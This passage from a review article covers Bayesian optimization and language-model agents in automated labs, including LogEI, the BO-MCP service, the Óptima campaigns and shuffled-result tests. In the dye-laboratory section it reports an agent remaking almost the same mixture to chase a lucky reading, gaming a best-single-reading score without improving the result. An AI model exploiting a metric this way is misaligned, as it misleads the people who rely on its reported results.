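The two candidates now score about −813 and −773, which a computer can compare. Taking the logarithm of the old result would not have worked because that result was already zero, so the repair needed a separate way to calculate $\log h$ without computing $h$ itself. According to *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024), the new version, LogEI, performs significantly better in practice.

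The libraries BoTorch and Optuna both include this repair, called logEI, according to *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024). The paper also warns that people use the same name for a different function in a third library, SMAC3, which fits the model to the logarithm of the results. Laboratories have adopted the repair along with the software. The dye campaigns used it, and so did *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026).

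The other repair, for searches with many settings, is to multiply the length-scale by $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of settings. If each setting runs from 0 to 1, the typical distance between two random experiments is $\sqrt{D/6}$, or 0.41 for one setting and 4.1 for a hundred. With a length-scale of 0.5, the kernel at that distance is 0.72 for one setting and about $10^{-15}$ for a hundred. With a hundred settings, the model therefore treats all experiments as unrelated and learns almost nothing. Multiplying the length-scale by $\sqrt D$ brings the kernel back to 0.72.

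*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) built this scaling into the prior on the length-scale. With that change, standard Bayesian optimization clearly beat the methods designed for such problems. BoTorch made a similar prior its default later that year. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls this change to the prior arguably the simplest solution so far, and notes that the rest of the algorithm is almost the same as the 1970s original. A poor default may therefore explain part of the weakness that Sahinidis sees in searches with dozens of settings.

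### How far defaults can go

These cases support the view that software will gradually take over fixing the faults. Somebody with the deepest level of knowledge solved each problem once, and later users get the solution by installing an update. Recalibration is also being built into software. *AiiDA-TrainsPot* (2025) includes it in an automatic program for training potentials, but rescales the committee's disagreement by one factor per property, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The method of Ho and colleagues could become a default too, since its benefit levelled off after about 25 calibration structures. Nair and Foppa want software that automatically tunes the surrogate, the acquisition function and the uncertainty method for each task.

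But the numerical fault in expected improvement, a widely used formula, persisted for almost fifty years, partly because loops kept running despite it. The two repairs also deal with computer arithmetic and the geometry of many dimensions, which are the same in every laboratory. Whether a training set is representative, or a representation leaves out something important, depends on the material and the goal, which a library's developers can't know in advance. Nair and Foppa find that no uncertainty method is best everywhere. New methods also bring new faults. A pretrained surrogate could help when data are scarce, but Nair and Foppa warn that it may confine the search to the kinds of material that dominated its pretraining.

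The first view therefore seems right about faults that recur in the same form, and the second about faults that depend on the problem. Software can still help with the second kind by running random checks and repeats by default, so that an operator at least learns that something is wrong. The same warning could mean that the potential needs more data, that its cutoff is too short, or that the reference calculations are inconsistent. More data would fix only the first, so the operator still has to diagnose the cause.

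## Can model fitting be left to a service the AI only calls?

An AI that has to notice a bad fit doesn't necessarily have to do the fitting. It can tell a separate program which settings can vary, what counts as success and what each experiment produced. The program then fits the surrogate, maximizes the acquisition function and returns the next experiment, so the AI never handles a kernel or a length-scale.

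People have used optimization libraries in roughly this way for years. Language-model agents can now do the same through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call other software.

### What the libraries settle

Three such libraries are BoTorch and Ax, both from Meta, and BayBE, from the German company Merck KGaA. Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *La Agente Óptima*, note that BoTorch and Ax can handle mixed numerical and categorical settings, constraints and parallel experiments. Someone still has to connect the library to the laboratory, configure the campaign and interpret its progress, which usually takes programming and some knowledge of Bayesian optimization.

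Their own service, BO-MCP, takes over much of the configuring. It can use either BoTorch or BayBE as its engine. With BoTorch, it follows fixed rules unless the caller overrides them:

- It spreads the first few experiments evenly over the search space, using at least one more experiment than there are settings.
- It then fits a Gaussian process and scores candidates with a noise-tolerant version of LogEI, the repaired form of expected improvement.
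- If there are two or more goals, it switches to expected hypervolume improvement.
- If there is one goal and at least 20 settings, it searches only a limited region around the best result so far.

BayBE, the default engine, can convert a molecule's structure into about 1,800 calculated properties, so that it treats similar solvents as similar. If the caller doesn't declare that the names stand for molecules, BayBE treats the names as unrelated labels.

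The service records the predicted result and uncertainty, where available, for each suggestion it gets from a fitted model. It offers fewer ways to check the model itself. Predicting each result from the others can expose a bad length-scale, but the service supports this test only with BoTorch, which is not the default engine.

In the last of the contact-angle campaigns described below, the decisions fell to these parties:

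| Who decided | What they decided |
|---|---|
| Human operator | Target, tolerance, number of rounds, upper limit on ethanol |
| Language-model agents | Engine, form of the objective, batch size, treatment of failed measurements |
| The service's defaults | Gaussian process, type of kernel, acquisition function |

### Two agents and an optimizer

Möller and colleagues built Óptima around BO-MCP. A coordinating agent talks to the scientist, interprets results and decides when to change the plan. A specialist agent writes and tests a Python program for the campaign and adds instructions for running it. BO-MCP stores the results and fits the surrogate.

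The coordinating agent starts the program, which then runs the loop without a language model. The program requests a candidate, sends it to the robot or simulation, and submits the result. A monitoring system alerts the coordinating agent when something fails or needs a decision. The specialist works in a separate context, which keeps details of the code out of the coordinating agent's discussion of the chemistry.

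Möller and colleagues compared this design with three alternatives, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They ran each design three times on each of two benchmarks, with 60 evaluations per run. One benchmark was the Ackley function, a mathematical surface with many false peaks, here with six variables and a best possible score of 1. The other was the palladium-catalysed reaction from the EDBO game.

| Design | Ackley, mean final score | Reaction runs reaching 90% yield | Mean evaluations to reach 90% | Language-model cost per run |
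|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes a program that calls BO-MCP | 0.77 | 3 of 3 | 25 | $1.61 |
| Coordinating agent writes that program | 0.56 | 3 of 3 | 38 | $0.83 |
| Coordinating agent calls BO-MCP at every step | 0.32 | 3 of 3 | 45 | $1.42 |
| Coordinating agent writes its own optimizer | 0.41 | 1 of 3 | 26, in the one successful run | $0.26 |

All nine runs with BO-MCP reached 90% on the reaction, compared with one of three runs without it. On the Ackley function, however, the agent that called BO-MCP step by step scored lower than the agent that wrote its own optimizer.

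BO-MCP did the fitting in the first three designs, so the differences between them must come from how the agents set it up and used it, or from luck, which is a real possibility with three runs per design. The highest point of this Ackley function is also at the exact centre of the search space, so any program that tried the midpoint would have got a perfect score.

Möller and colleagues then kept the full design and changed only the specialist's language model. The mean final Ackley score ranged from 0.36 with GLM-5.1 to 0.77 with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Of the 48 runs, 40 followed the whole protocol, and seven of the other eight did not run exactly 60 evaluations, as the protocol required. GPT-5.4 had an advantage because the developers had adjusted the specialist's instructions in response to GPT-5.4's early mistakes.

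These comparisons don't isolate the effect of machine learning knowledge. The first two designs used the same model with equivalent guidance, so they differed in how the agents divided the work. A weaker specialist may also write worse code without knowing less about Gaussian processes.

### The contact-angle campaign

The first laboratory test used RAISE, a robot that mixes liquids, places a drop on a surface and photographs the drop. It measures the contact angle, which is the angle between the edge of the drop and the surface. The more a liquid spreads, the smaller the angle. The operator asked for a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent SDS with a contact angle of 65°, give or take 1°.

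Óptima chose two starting mixtures based on the literature, and they gave contact angles of 71.4° and 72.7°. The specialist had written a program that recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, the angle of a drop that doesn't wet the surface at all. A few rounds later, BO-MCP proposed 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The program entered 180°, and the next eight proposals stayed below 20% ethanol.

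The false entry distorted the surrogate's predictions for similar mixtures. The starting mixtures had missed the target by 6° and 8°, while this entry missed it by 115°. Such an entry can also hide differences between real results, because many programs rescale results to a standard deviation of 1 before fitting. If 13 results lie near 71° and one is 180°, the standard deviation is about 29°, so a real difference of 2° shrinks to 0.07.

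The operator then told Óptima about the ethanol limit, which the original request had left out. The specialist lowered the maximum to 50% and restarted from the 13 valid results. Within two rounds, the search reached 68.6° at 32% ethanol. But two more measurements failed between 30% and 36% ethanol, close to the best mixture so far, and the program still recorded each failure as 180°.

This time a backlight had shifted slightly, and the image software could no longer trace the drop's outline. The mixtures were fine. The experimentalist found the cause, but nobody told Óptima during the campaign.

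While reviewing the results, Óptima identified the 180° entries as the cause of the distortion. It proposed treating a failed measurement as missing data, so the program would retry the same mixture up to twice and then drop the suggestion without submitting a number. With the operator's approval, the specialist combined the earlier data, removed the duplicates and false entries, and started a new campaign from 18 valid results. Five more rounds ran without a failure and reached 68.1°.

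There was time for one more experiment, and Óptima chose it without the optimizer. It combined the maximum ethanol level, 50%, with the SDS level that had worked best so far. The result was 67.8°, the best of the session but still outside the target. Óptima judged that these ingredients probably couldn't reach 65° and recommended repeating the measurement before drawing a chemical conclusion.

That caution was justified. The robot had measured one mixture three times during the session and got 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°. This spread of 2.2° is larger than the 0.8° improvement from 68.6° to 67.8°. Óptima had not used these repeats in its analysis.

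### What the diagnosis required

To find the fault, Óptima had to know that the instrument had never measured 180° and that a surrogate uses every number it receives to predict neighbouring mixtures. It did not have to examine the kernel or the likelihood. This was an easy case of diagnosing a bad fit, and a careful chemist could probably have found the fault in the log after being told in one sentence what a surrogate does.

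The service had not caused the problem. BO-MCP already let callers drop a suggestion without giving a result, but the specialist's first program didn't use that option. The specialist also missed a chance to fix the problem when it removed the first false entry but left in place the rule that had produced it.

Óptima could not have found the backlight fault from the numbers alone, because a missing value looks the same whatever caused it. Möller and colleagues conclude that agents need access to camera images and the state of the equipment. Interpreting this information requires knowledge of the laboratory.

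### The flow-chemistry campaign

The second platform, RoboChem-Flex, pumps small portions of reaction mixture through a lit tube and measures the yield by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). The task was to attach a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. Óptima could vary seven settings, including which of five light-absorbing catalysts to use.

The operator first asked for a high yield and environmentally friendly conditions. Óptima defined a "green score" $G$ from 0 to 100 that rewarded using less reagent and less light, and combined it with the percentage yield $Y$ roughly as

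$$D=\left(\frac{Y}{100}\right)^{0.8}\left(\frac{G}{100}\right)^{0.2}$$

The best of six starting experiments gave a yield of 30.0%, and 14 more raised the best yield to 48.5%. The operator then asked for yield alone. Óptima transferred the 20 results to a new campaign, and the first suggestion gave 58.8%.

Óptima attributed the jump to dropping the green score, which had discouraged larger amounts of catalyst and reagent. That can't be the whole explanation, because the new recipe was also better by the old goal, with a $D$ of 0.62 compared with 0.54 for the previous best. The optimizer hadn't found it while working toward that goal.

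The difficult judgements were mostly about the measurements. In one run, the software calculated a yield of 25% but rejected the result because the NMR peak was too broad. A repeat passed and gave 48.5%. If the software had accepted the first number, the surrogate would have modelled the best recipe so far as mediocre. When another recipe failed twice, Óptima traced the failures to a limit on peak width and advised giving up on it. The operator asked for one more try, which gave 45.1%.

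Later, three of five accepted results showed no product. The program was set to stop after five zeros in a row, so it kept going and passed these results to the surrogate. A technician then had everything from that period discarded, and Óptima restarted from the earlier data.

Möller and colleagues compared the campaign with one in which a person had set up and supervised Bayesian optimization of the same reaction on the same platform:

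| | Human-directed | Óptima |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Best yield after about €98 of consumables | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Consumables | €229.56 | €98.00 |
| Electricity | €2.96 | €3.79 |
| Language model | None | €100.79 |
| Total | €232.51 | €202.58 |

Óptima's campaign cost 13% less, mainly because the operators stopped it earlier. The human-directed campaign had already reached 63.9% at its tenth experiment, which was part of the starting set a person had designed. Óptima's best recipe used less reagent, turning 19.6% of the mass of the reactants into product, compared with 15.3% for the best human-directed recipe. Möller and colleagues do not claim that either search was better, since one pair of campaigns isn't enough to show which is better.

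The cost advantage could also disappear if omitted costs were counted. The totals leave out the operators' time and the runs that didn't enter the final record. Möller and colleagues count seven such runs, although at least eleven appear in their conversation log. If each used an average of €4.26 in consumables, seven would add about €30 and cancel the saving. The human-directed campaign may also have had unrecorded runs.

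### A service for school students

*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes a simpler system. The user uploads a list of candidate experiments and describes the campaign in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a workflow, and software checks that every tool and setting in it exists. The user can then edit the workflow as on-screen blocks before a conventional program runs it.

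Several language models were given ten workflows to build, and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and some models small enough to run locally got all ten right. But the published example already specifies four random experiments followed by eight chosen by PHYSBO, a Bayesian optimization program. The models had to translate a campaign design into a workflow, which is much easier than creating the design.

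At a Tokyo science museum, 21 school students tried the system on a colour-matching robot. They gave it an average usability score of 71.8, slightly above the usual 68. Their least favourable answers were about needing technical support and having to learn a lot first. Still, the trial shows that an operator needs to know little to run a fit.

One weakness of the interface is that the tool for reporting a result has to return a single number, which leaves no obvious way to report a failed measurement. A developer who needed one might well invent a stand-in value, as Óptima's specialist did in the contact-angle campaign.

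### Where the understanding goes

Such a service probably removes most of the need to understand fitting. The faults that people and agents found in these campaigns came from false data, unreliable measurements and missing limits, while the default surrogate needed no repair. In a separate search for porous materials, Óptima found that most combinations of the building blocks could not form a structure. It replaced the three separate variables with a list of compatible combinations and kept the earlier results. To do this, Óptima had to understand how the search space was represented, but it did not have to change the fitting method.

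However, a poor fit could easily have gone unnoticed, because it would have looked like a slow campaign, and Möller and colleagues did not repeat the laboratory campaigns with a different surrogate.

The opposing view is that the understanding has only moved to the tools' developers and the specialist agent. The libraries' developers chose the kernels, BO-MCP's developers wrote the rules for selecting a method, and the specialist agent decided how to start, what to optimize and how to record failures. The specialist was also a general-purpose language model, which had presumably learned much about machine learning in training. Nobody tested a specialist that lacked this knowledge.

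Both views are partly right, depending on how much the caller can change. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) lets the agent override a suggestion, narrow the ranges or switch acquisition functions during a run, so the agent has to know what an acquisition function does. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) restricts the agent more by passing both the agent's prior knowledge and the experimental results through a surrogate and a feasibility check.

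With a fixed service and a standard problem, the caller mainly needs to know the chemistry and to understand that every submitted number affects later suggestions. Developers could reduce the need for that understanding by having callers mark each result as valid, failed or impossible.

Unusual problems are harder to leave to a service, which can offer only the methods its developers have included. Hickman, Sim and colleagues (2025), who built a library called Atlas for self-driving labs, argue that these labs need a flexible set of algorithms because their equipment and scientific questions vary. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, for example, assumes a fixed procedure with a measurement at the end. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, extended it to procedures with several stages, where an intermediate measurement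 can guide what to do next. An AI that could only call a service would have had to ignore those intermediate measurements until someone else added the new method.

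## Can a language model choose the experiments itself?

BO-MCP fits a surrogate so that the agent calling it doesn't have to. In a simpler arrangement with no surrogate, a program puts every past experiment and its result into a language model's prompt, and the model chooses the next experiment.

This relies on in-context learning, which is a language model's use of examples in its prompt to make predictions, with no change to its weights. A Gaussian process and a language model can both predict the result $y$ of an untested experiment $x$ from the past data $D$. The difference is in what changes when new data arrive:

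$$\text{Gaussian process: } p\big(y\mid x,D,\hat\theta(D)\big)\qquad\text{language model: } p_{\theta_0}\big(y\mid x,D\big)$$

The loop refits the Gaussian process's hyperparameters $\hat\theta$ to the data after each result. The language model's weights $\theta_0$ don't change during the campaign, and the model receives the data only as text. In 2023, Mayk Caldas Ramos and colleagues proposed using in-context learning to search for catalysts. Most agents name the next experiment directly, without writing out a prediction, so the language model replaces the acquisition function as well as the Gaussian process.

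A language model has already learned a lot of chemistry and biology from its training data, so it could propose good experiments without using any of the campaign's results. The campaign would still look successful, even though the loop would not actually be closed.

### Shuffling the results

Most tests of whether a language model can choose experiments come from genetics. In a CRISPR screen, biologists disable or alter genes one at a time in living cells and measure what changes. A gene is a hit if its loss produces the change they are looking for. There are about 19,000 candidate genes and the budget is limited, so the order in which biologists test them matters.

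In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose the experiments. After each round, their agent reads the results and lists the genes to test next. It needs no separately trained machine learning model or acquisition function. Across six datasets, it was on average 21% better at finding hits than the Bayesian optimizers they compared it with.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether the agent was using the results. They ran it once with the true results and once with shuffled results, in which each gene the agent had tested was given another gene's outcome. The agent still saw the same mixture of high and low values, but the values no longer corresponded to the genes. An agent that learns from results should do worse when they are shuffled.

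Each run had five rounds of 128 genes. Averaged over five datasets, the agents found this many hits:

| Language model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Shuffling did not worsen the results for any of them. Picking genes at random found about 30 hits, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the model clearly had some useful information about which genes matter, but it didn't learn more as the campaign went on. Qwen did no better than chance in either condition.

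The small models contained useful information that they did not use. Gupta and colleagues took Qwen's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each gene inside the model, and fitted a linear model to them with a bonus for uncertainty. This method found 54 hits on average, about twice as many as Qwen found when prompted directly.

Gupta and colleagues also tried having the language model name five promising genes and a program fill the rest of the batch with the most similar untested genes. With Claude Sonnet 4, this found 91 hits on average, compared with 48 when random genes replaced the model's five. They concluded that language models supply good prior knowledge but need a separate mechanism for learning from results. They didn't run the shuffling test on Claude Sonnet 4 or anything newer, so the conclusion applies to models that were already getting old when the paper came out.

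### A newer model passes the test

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (March 2026), Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues repeated the test with two later models. Their data describe how cells look under a microscope after losing one of about 8,000 genes. The agent picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds, trying to find those whose loss changes a particular feature of the image. They ran each condition ten times for each of ten features.

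| What the agent saw | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | Not tested | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |

Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from the results, much like the models of 2025. Sonnet 4.6 gained about nine hits from them, but the gain disappeared when it was given false results. A Gaussian process found 19.5 hits, and random selection found 11.

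Sonnet 4.6 did better partly because it proposed fewer genes that were missing from the library. About 45% of Sonnet 4.5's proposals were missing, compared with 9% of Sonnet 4.6's, although the prompt listed the available genes. The missing genes were real and often from the right family, but the program had to replace them with random picks. So Sonnet 4.5 may have learned something from the results but failed to turn it into valid picks. Wainrib and colleagues note that Sonnet 4.6 may also have better biological knowledge or handle long prompts better, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

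When one member of a protein complex turned out to be a hit, the newer agent tested the other members. A Gaussian process also relies on the assumption that similar candidates give similar results, but someone must supply a kernel that defines which genes are similar, whereas the language model already has that information. Wainrib and colleagues deliberately used a basic kernel, built from a database of protein interactions, so a better one would probably have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

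The agent also had help from a program that counted which opening letters were most common in the names of successful genes and added them to the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so this gave the language model a crude statistical summary of the data that it didn't have to produce itself.

### Keeping a surrogate within reach

Gene names give a language model a lot of information, but many experiments are described only by numbers, such as a temperature and a flow rate, which give it less.

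*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (July 2026) tested whether a language model can choose experiments, using Claude Opus 4.8 in two roles. In the first, a program called LLAMBO shows the model a table of past trials and prompts it to propose the next one. In the second, the model acts as an agent called Sara, which can also run commands and consult a Gaussian process surrogate, whose suggestions it may override. Most earlier hybrids of language models and surrogates fixed the language model's role in advance. For example, in BORA, by Cissé and colleagues, a preset rule determines when the language model is used, based on the surrogate's uncertainty and whether progress has stalled.

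Four of the test problems were simulated chemical reactions with six settings and a budget of 40 experiments. Both language-model methods received a short description naming the reaction and its usual catalyst. The Bayesian optimization library Ax received only the numbers. The table shows how far the best yield fell short of the maximum, in percentage points:

| Simulated reaction | Ax | LLAMBO | Sara |
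|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura | 1.3 | 38.6 | 0.5 |
| Mizoroki–Heck | 2.3 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig | 7.4 | 38.8 | 0.3 |
| Grignard | 7.0 | 36.6 | 1.8 |

LLAMBO started well, because its language model could suggest roughly the right conditions for each reaction, but then it stopped improving. Ax started slowly and kept improving, while Sara started well and kept improving. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of chemical knowledge, since the developers wrote formulas whose best conditions match what each reaction is known to need. The best conditions for a real reaction could differ more from what chemists expect.

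On mathematical test functions with no description, LLAMBO was sometimes worse than spreading the trials evenly over the search space. Sara roughly matched Ax.

In another test, the developers removed Sara's Gaussian process surrogate and left it with a command line. Sara still reached about the same final yields on the simulated reactions, so the Gaussian process apparently doesn't explain its advantage over LLAMBO on those problems. LLAMBO seems to have lacked the ability to work through the data between trials, which doesn't require a Gaussian process.

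Without the surrogate, Sara varied one setting at a time or fitted quadratic curves to recent results and moved to their minimum. On one problem with a constraint, it wrote its own Gaussian process and a complete Bayesian optimization loop. It had no scientific libraries, so it also wrote the linear algebra in plain Python.

The surrogate did help on harder functions with up to 16 settings. These were random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, which is the kind a Gaussian process models best, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to laboratory data. The developers used random functions because good scores on well-known test functions may reflect memory as much as skill. On a standard function with ten settings, the agent without the surrogate recognized the function in all ten runs, even though the variables had new names and the optimum had moved. It then used what it knew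 about the function's shape.

The agent could use the surrogate but had to judge when to trust it. In every campaign whose commands the developers plotted, Sara asked for diagnostics, which report how well the surrogate predicts results left out of the fit and which settings matter most. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on the ten-setting function, where success depended on using these tools well. The gap was smaller on problems where prior knowledge gave a good start.

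### Learning how to experiment from old experiments

A much larger test on CRISPR screens had appeared by September 2026. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,389 past screens and held back 20 recent ones for testing. Each method could test about 1,000 genes per screen, around 5% of the library. Its score is the number of hits it found divided by the number expected from random selection.

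In this test, the language model could see which genes it had already tried but not the results. Withholding the results is a fairer way to measure how much they help than shuffling them, because shuffled results can mislead a model that uses them.

| Method | With results | Without results |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | Not listed |
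| Best surrogate fitted to each screen alone | 2.59 | – |

Every language model tested this way did worse without results, so all of them were learning something from the results, but not much. Random selection scores about 1, and Gemini kept roughly nine-tenths of its lead over that score when it saw no results.

Seeing the results helped far more in Wainrib and colleagues' test, with a gain of 44% for Sonnet 4.6. Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference, because a model that can already guess most of the answer has less to gain from the experiments. Without results, Sonnet 4.6 found fewer than twice as many hits as random selection in the microscope data, whereas Gemini found over four times as many in the CRISPR screens.

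The surrogates that learned each screen from scratch performed much worse than the language models, so prior knowledge helps when 1,000 tests have to cover a whole genome.

Edwards and colleagues also trained a small network, AssayFormer, to choose experiments. It has about 4.4 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a large language model. It reads the results so far and keeps its weights fixed during the campaign, as a language model does, but it was trained only for this task, on 1,349 old screens. It first learned to predict the remaining hits in a screen from a random selection of the results. It then ran whole simulated campaigns and earned reward only for hits beyond those that a version ignoring the results would have found.

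AssayFormer scored 4.83, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it began slowly and gained much more from the results. In one screen, knowing the outcomes for the first 300 genes raised the number of hits in its next batch from 7 to 11. The best method scored 5.67 by having the language model choose the experiments for the first three rounds and AssayFormer choose those for the other seven.

The loop with AssayFormer never refits anything because the network was trained beforehand on old screens. Its performance kept rising as that training set grew, and its developers saw no sign of it levelling off. A laboratory with a new kind of experiment and no archive of past screens couldn't train such a network. Extra training also helped a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, which improved from 2.65 to 3.69 after training on campaigns run by GLM-5.1 and then on its own simulated ones.

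### What changes the next choice

A final score can't show why an agent chose a particular experiment. *Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, October 2026) examines an agent's individual decisions. The agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had 20 trials to find good settings for fine-tuning a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical quantity such as a flow changes over time.

They stopped logged campaigns partway, swapped the scores among the trials, and asked the model for its next choice. The choice changed in all 18 campaigns, typically by the equivalent of switching one of the twelve settings, such as how many steps ahead the network had to predict in training. As a control, they kept each score with its trial but rewrote it in another notation, such as 1.29e-2 for 0.0129. This had no more effect than asking the same question twice.

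The model's choices therefore depended on which settings had received which scores. Chan and Mora Jimenez caution that this doesn't show the choices were sensible or that they improved the result.

Prior knowledge gave the model a head start. Before it saw any score, its first proposal was typically better than 92% of randomly chosen settings. After 20 trials, it had beaten random search in all 36 comparisons and a standard optimizer in 35. But this was knowledge of machine learning, such as what learning rate suits a fine-tuning run. Changing the description of the physics from one equation to another doubled the typical learning rate in the first proposal.

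### Where to put the language model in the loop

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) compared several ways of dividing the work. The comparison used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash inside Codex, a program that lets a model write and run code. The tasks included mathematical functions, database settings and chip layouts, but no laboratory experiments. Methods scored higher if they found good solutions early as well as at the end.

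| Who chose the trials | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent for the opening, then TuRBO | 0.570 |
| Agent throughout | 0.569 |
| Agent for the opening, then a Gaussian process | 0.524 |
| Agent adjusting the settings of a Gaussian process search | 0.516 |
| An optimizer that a language model wrote in advance | 0.501 |
| TuRBO alone | 0.475 |
| Fixed Gaussian process alone | 0.451 |

Language models helped most when they could choose experiments freely at the start. TuRBO could then choose the rest without worsening the results. TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimization that searches a limited region around the best result, so this version of the loop still fits a surrogate. The handover to AssayFormer was similar, although the tasks have little in common.

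When the agent could only adjust a Gaussian process, it lost about half of its advantage over a fixed Gaussian process. Giving it more tools didn't help either. In a related test on eight tasks, the agent scored 0.589 with no Gaussian process, 0.574 when it could ask one for suggestions, and 0.538 when it also had predictions and diagnostics. Even with all the tools available, it used only its own Python code in 35% of rounds. For one chip layout, it fitted a straight-line model to the layouts it had tried and used the pattern to build a better layout.

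Writing code made a large difference. Chen and colleagues compared the agent with the same language model naming each trial directly from the task and the history:

| Task | Names trials directly | Agent with code | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.497 |
| Hyperparameters of machine learning models | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 |
| Database settings | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.531 |
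| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 |

The language model lost to the Gaussian process on three of the four without code, but with code it won on three and nearly matched it on the other. The agent also had a workspace that persisted between trials, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from fitting models.

Hiding what the variables meant lowered the agent's average score on six realistic tasks from 0.595 to 0.465. Giving the agent detailed expert advice in addition to the variable names didn't help on average, because it improved some searches and misdirected others.

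The choice of language model also matters. On a set of five tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.591 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.584, while a Gaussian process averaged 0.493. Three of the seven language models did worse than the Gaussian process. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did so well at choosing fine-tuning settings for Chan and Mora Jimenez, scored lowest.

### What the agent fitted in the dye laboratory

The dye campaigns of November 2026 tested these questions on a real robot. Claude Opus 5 matched all three targets without being told that its variables stood for dyes, while the Bayesian optimizer missed the third.

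Qin and colleagues logged what the language model did. It never chose to use Bayesian optimization, although it had BoTorch and a general machine learning library installed. Instead, it wrote short programs to fit curves.

| Target | First use of code | Models fitted during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixture 11, after the match | Straight lines, Hill curve |
| 2 | Mixture 9 | Saturating exponential, Hill curve, power law, straight lines |
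| 3 | Mixture 6 | Straight lines, Michaelis–Menten curve, Hill curves |

A Hill curve describes a response that rises and then levels off:

$$y=y_{\max}\,\frac{x^{n}}{K^{n}+x^{n}}$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $K$ is the amount of dye that gives half of it, and $n$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The Michaelis–Menten curve is the same formula with $n=1$. Because these curves have so few unknowns, a handful of mixtures is enough to fit one. A Gaussian process assumes only that nearby mixtures give similar results, so it usually needs more data to learn the same curve. This may be why the agent was faster, and it suggests the advantage would shrink on a problem that no simple curve describes.

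On target 1, the agent found a match before running any code. It tried the centre and the four pure liquids, noticed that one input mattered most, and chose the next few mixtures by reasoning from the readings. This is the clearest case here of a language model choosing experiments without fitting anything in software. The problem was easy, though, with three free settings and a smooth response.

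For the first two targets, the optimizer needed 21 and 34 mixtures and the agent needed 10 and 23. These counts include the optimizer's 12 random mixtures and the agent's opening survey of five. Without them, the optimizer needed 9 and 22 and the agent needed 5 and 18. A lead of four mixtures in a single campaign could easily be luck. The optimizer also matched target 2 more accurately, with about half the agent's error. Its failure on target 3 is harder to dismiss, but it used the library's default kernel and noise model, and nobody adjusted them during the campaign.

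Once the agent had decided that only measurement noise separated it from a perfect score, it kept remaking almost the same mixture to get a lucky reading, a behavior that laboratories should watch for. On target 3, it ran simulations to work out how best to do this. The strategy made sense because the score was the single best reading, but it didn't improve the mixture. A chemist would have averaged the repeats, or stopped to save dye.

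The language model cost about $21 in total for the three agent campaigns. Each choice took 19 seconds, compared with 16 for the optimizer, and the robot's work took far longer than either.

### Fitting in another form

Language models can choose experiments without a refitted surrogate, and in CRISPR screens the current ones choose better than surrogates trained from scratch. Most of that ability comes from the text they were trained on before the campaign, and the campaign's results adjust their choices only modestly.

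This works best when the candidates have meaningful names and a rough answer is good enough. When the problem is mostly numerical, or the last few per cent of yield matter, the agents that do well fit models. They choose a curve, detect when it fits poorly, and replace it. On the four levels of machine learning knowledge, this is configuring and diagnosing, which the agent does during the run instead of leaving it to a person beforehand. Such an agent must do more modelling than the caller of a service like BO-MCP, who can keep the surrogate's default settings.

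The knowledge involved is often fairly ordinary, though. Any chemist learns about straight lines and saturation curves, and Michaelis–Menten is a standard formula in biochemistry. An AI that knew this much statistics but nothing about neural networks might have matched the dyes just as quickly. These tests can't confirm this, because every language model in them had also learned about machine learning. At least one knew enough to build a Gaussian process from scratch when nobody had given it one.

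## Can AI agents train interatomic potentials unaided?

In the dye laboratory, fitting a curve was optional, and Claude Opus 5 found a match for one target before it had fitted anything. An agent that builds an interatomic potential has to fit a model, so this loop should be the most likely to require machine learning knowledge from its operator.

Few AI agents have tried to train interatomic potentials. *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) surveys 61 agents for computational chemistry and cites only six that develop potentials. Three systems from spring 2026 are useful to compare because the agent handled a different part of the job in each.

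### A potential that never saw the atoms switch

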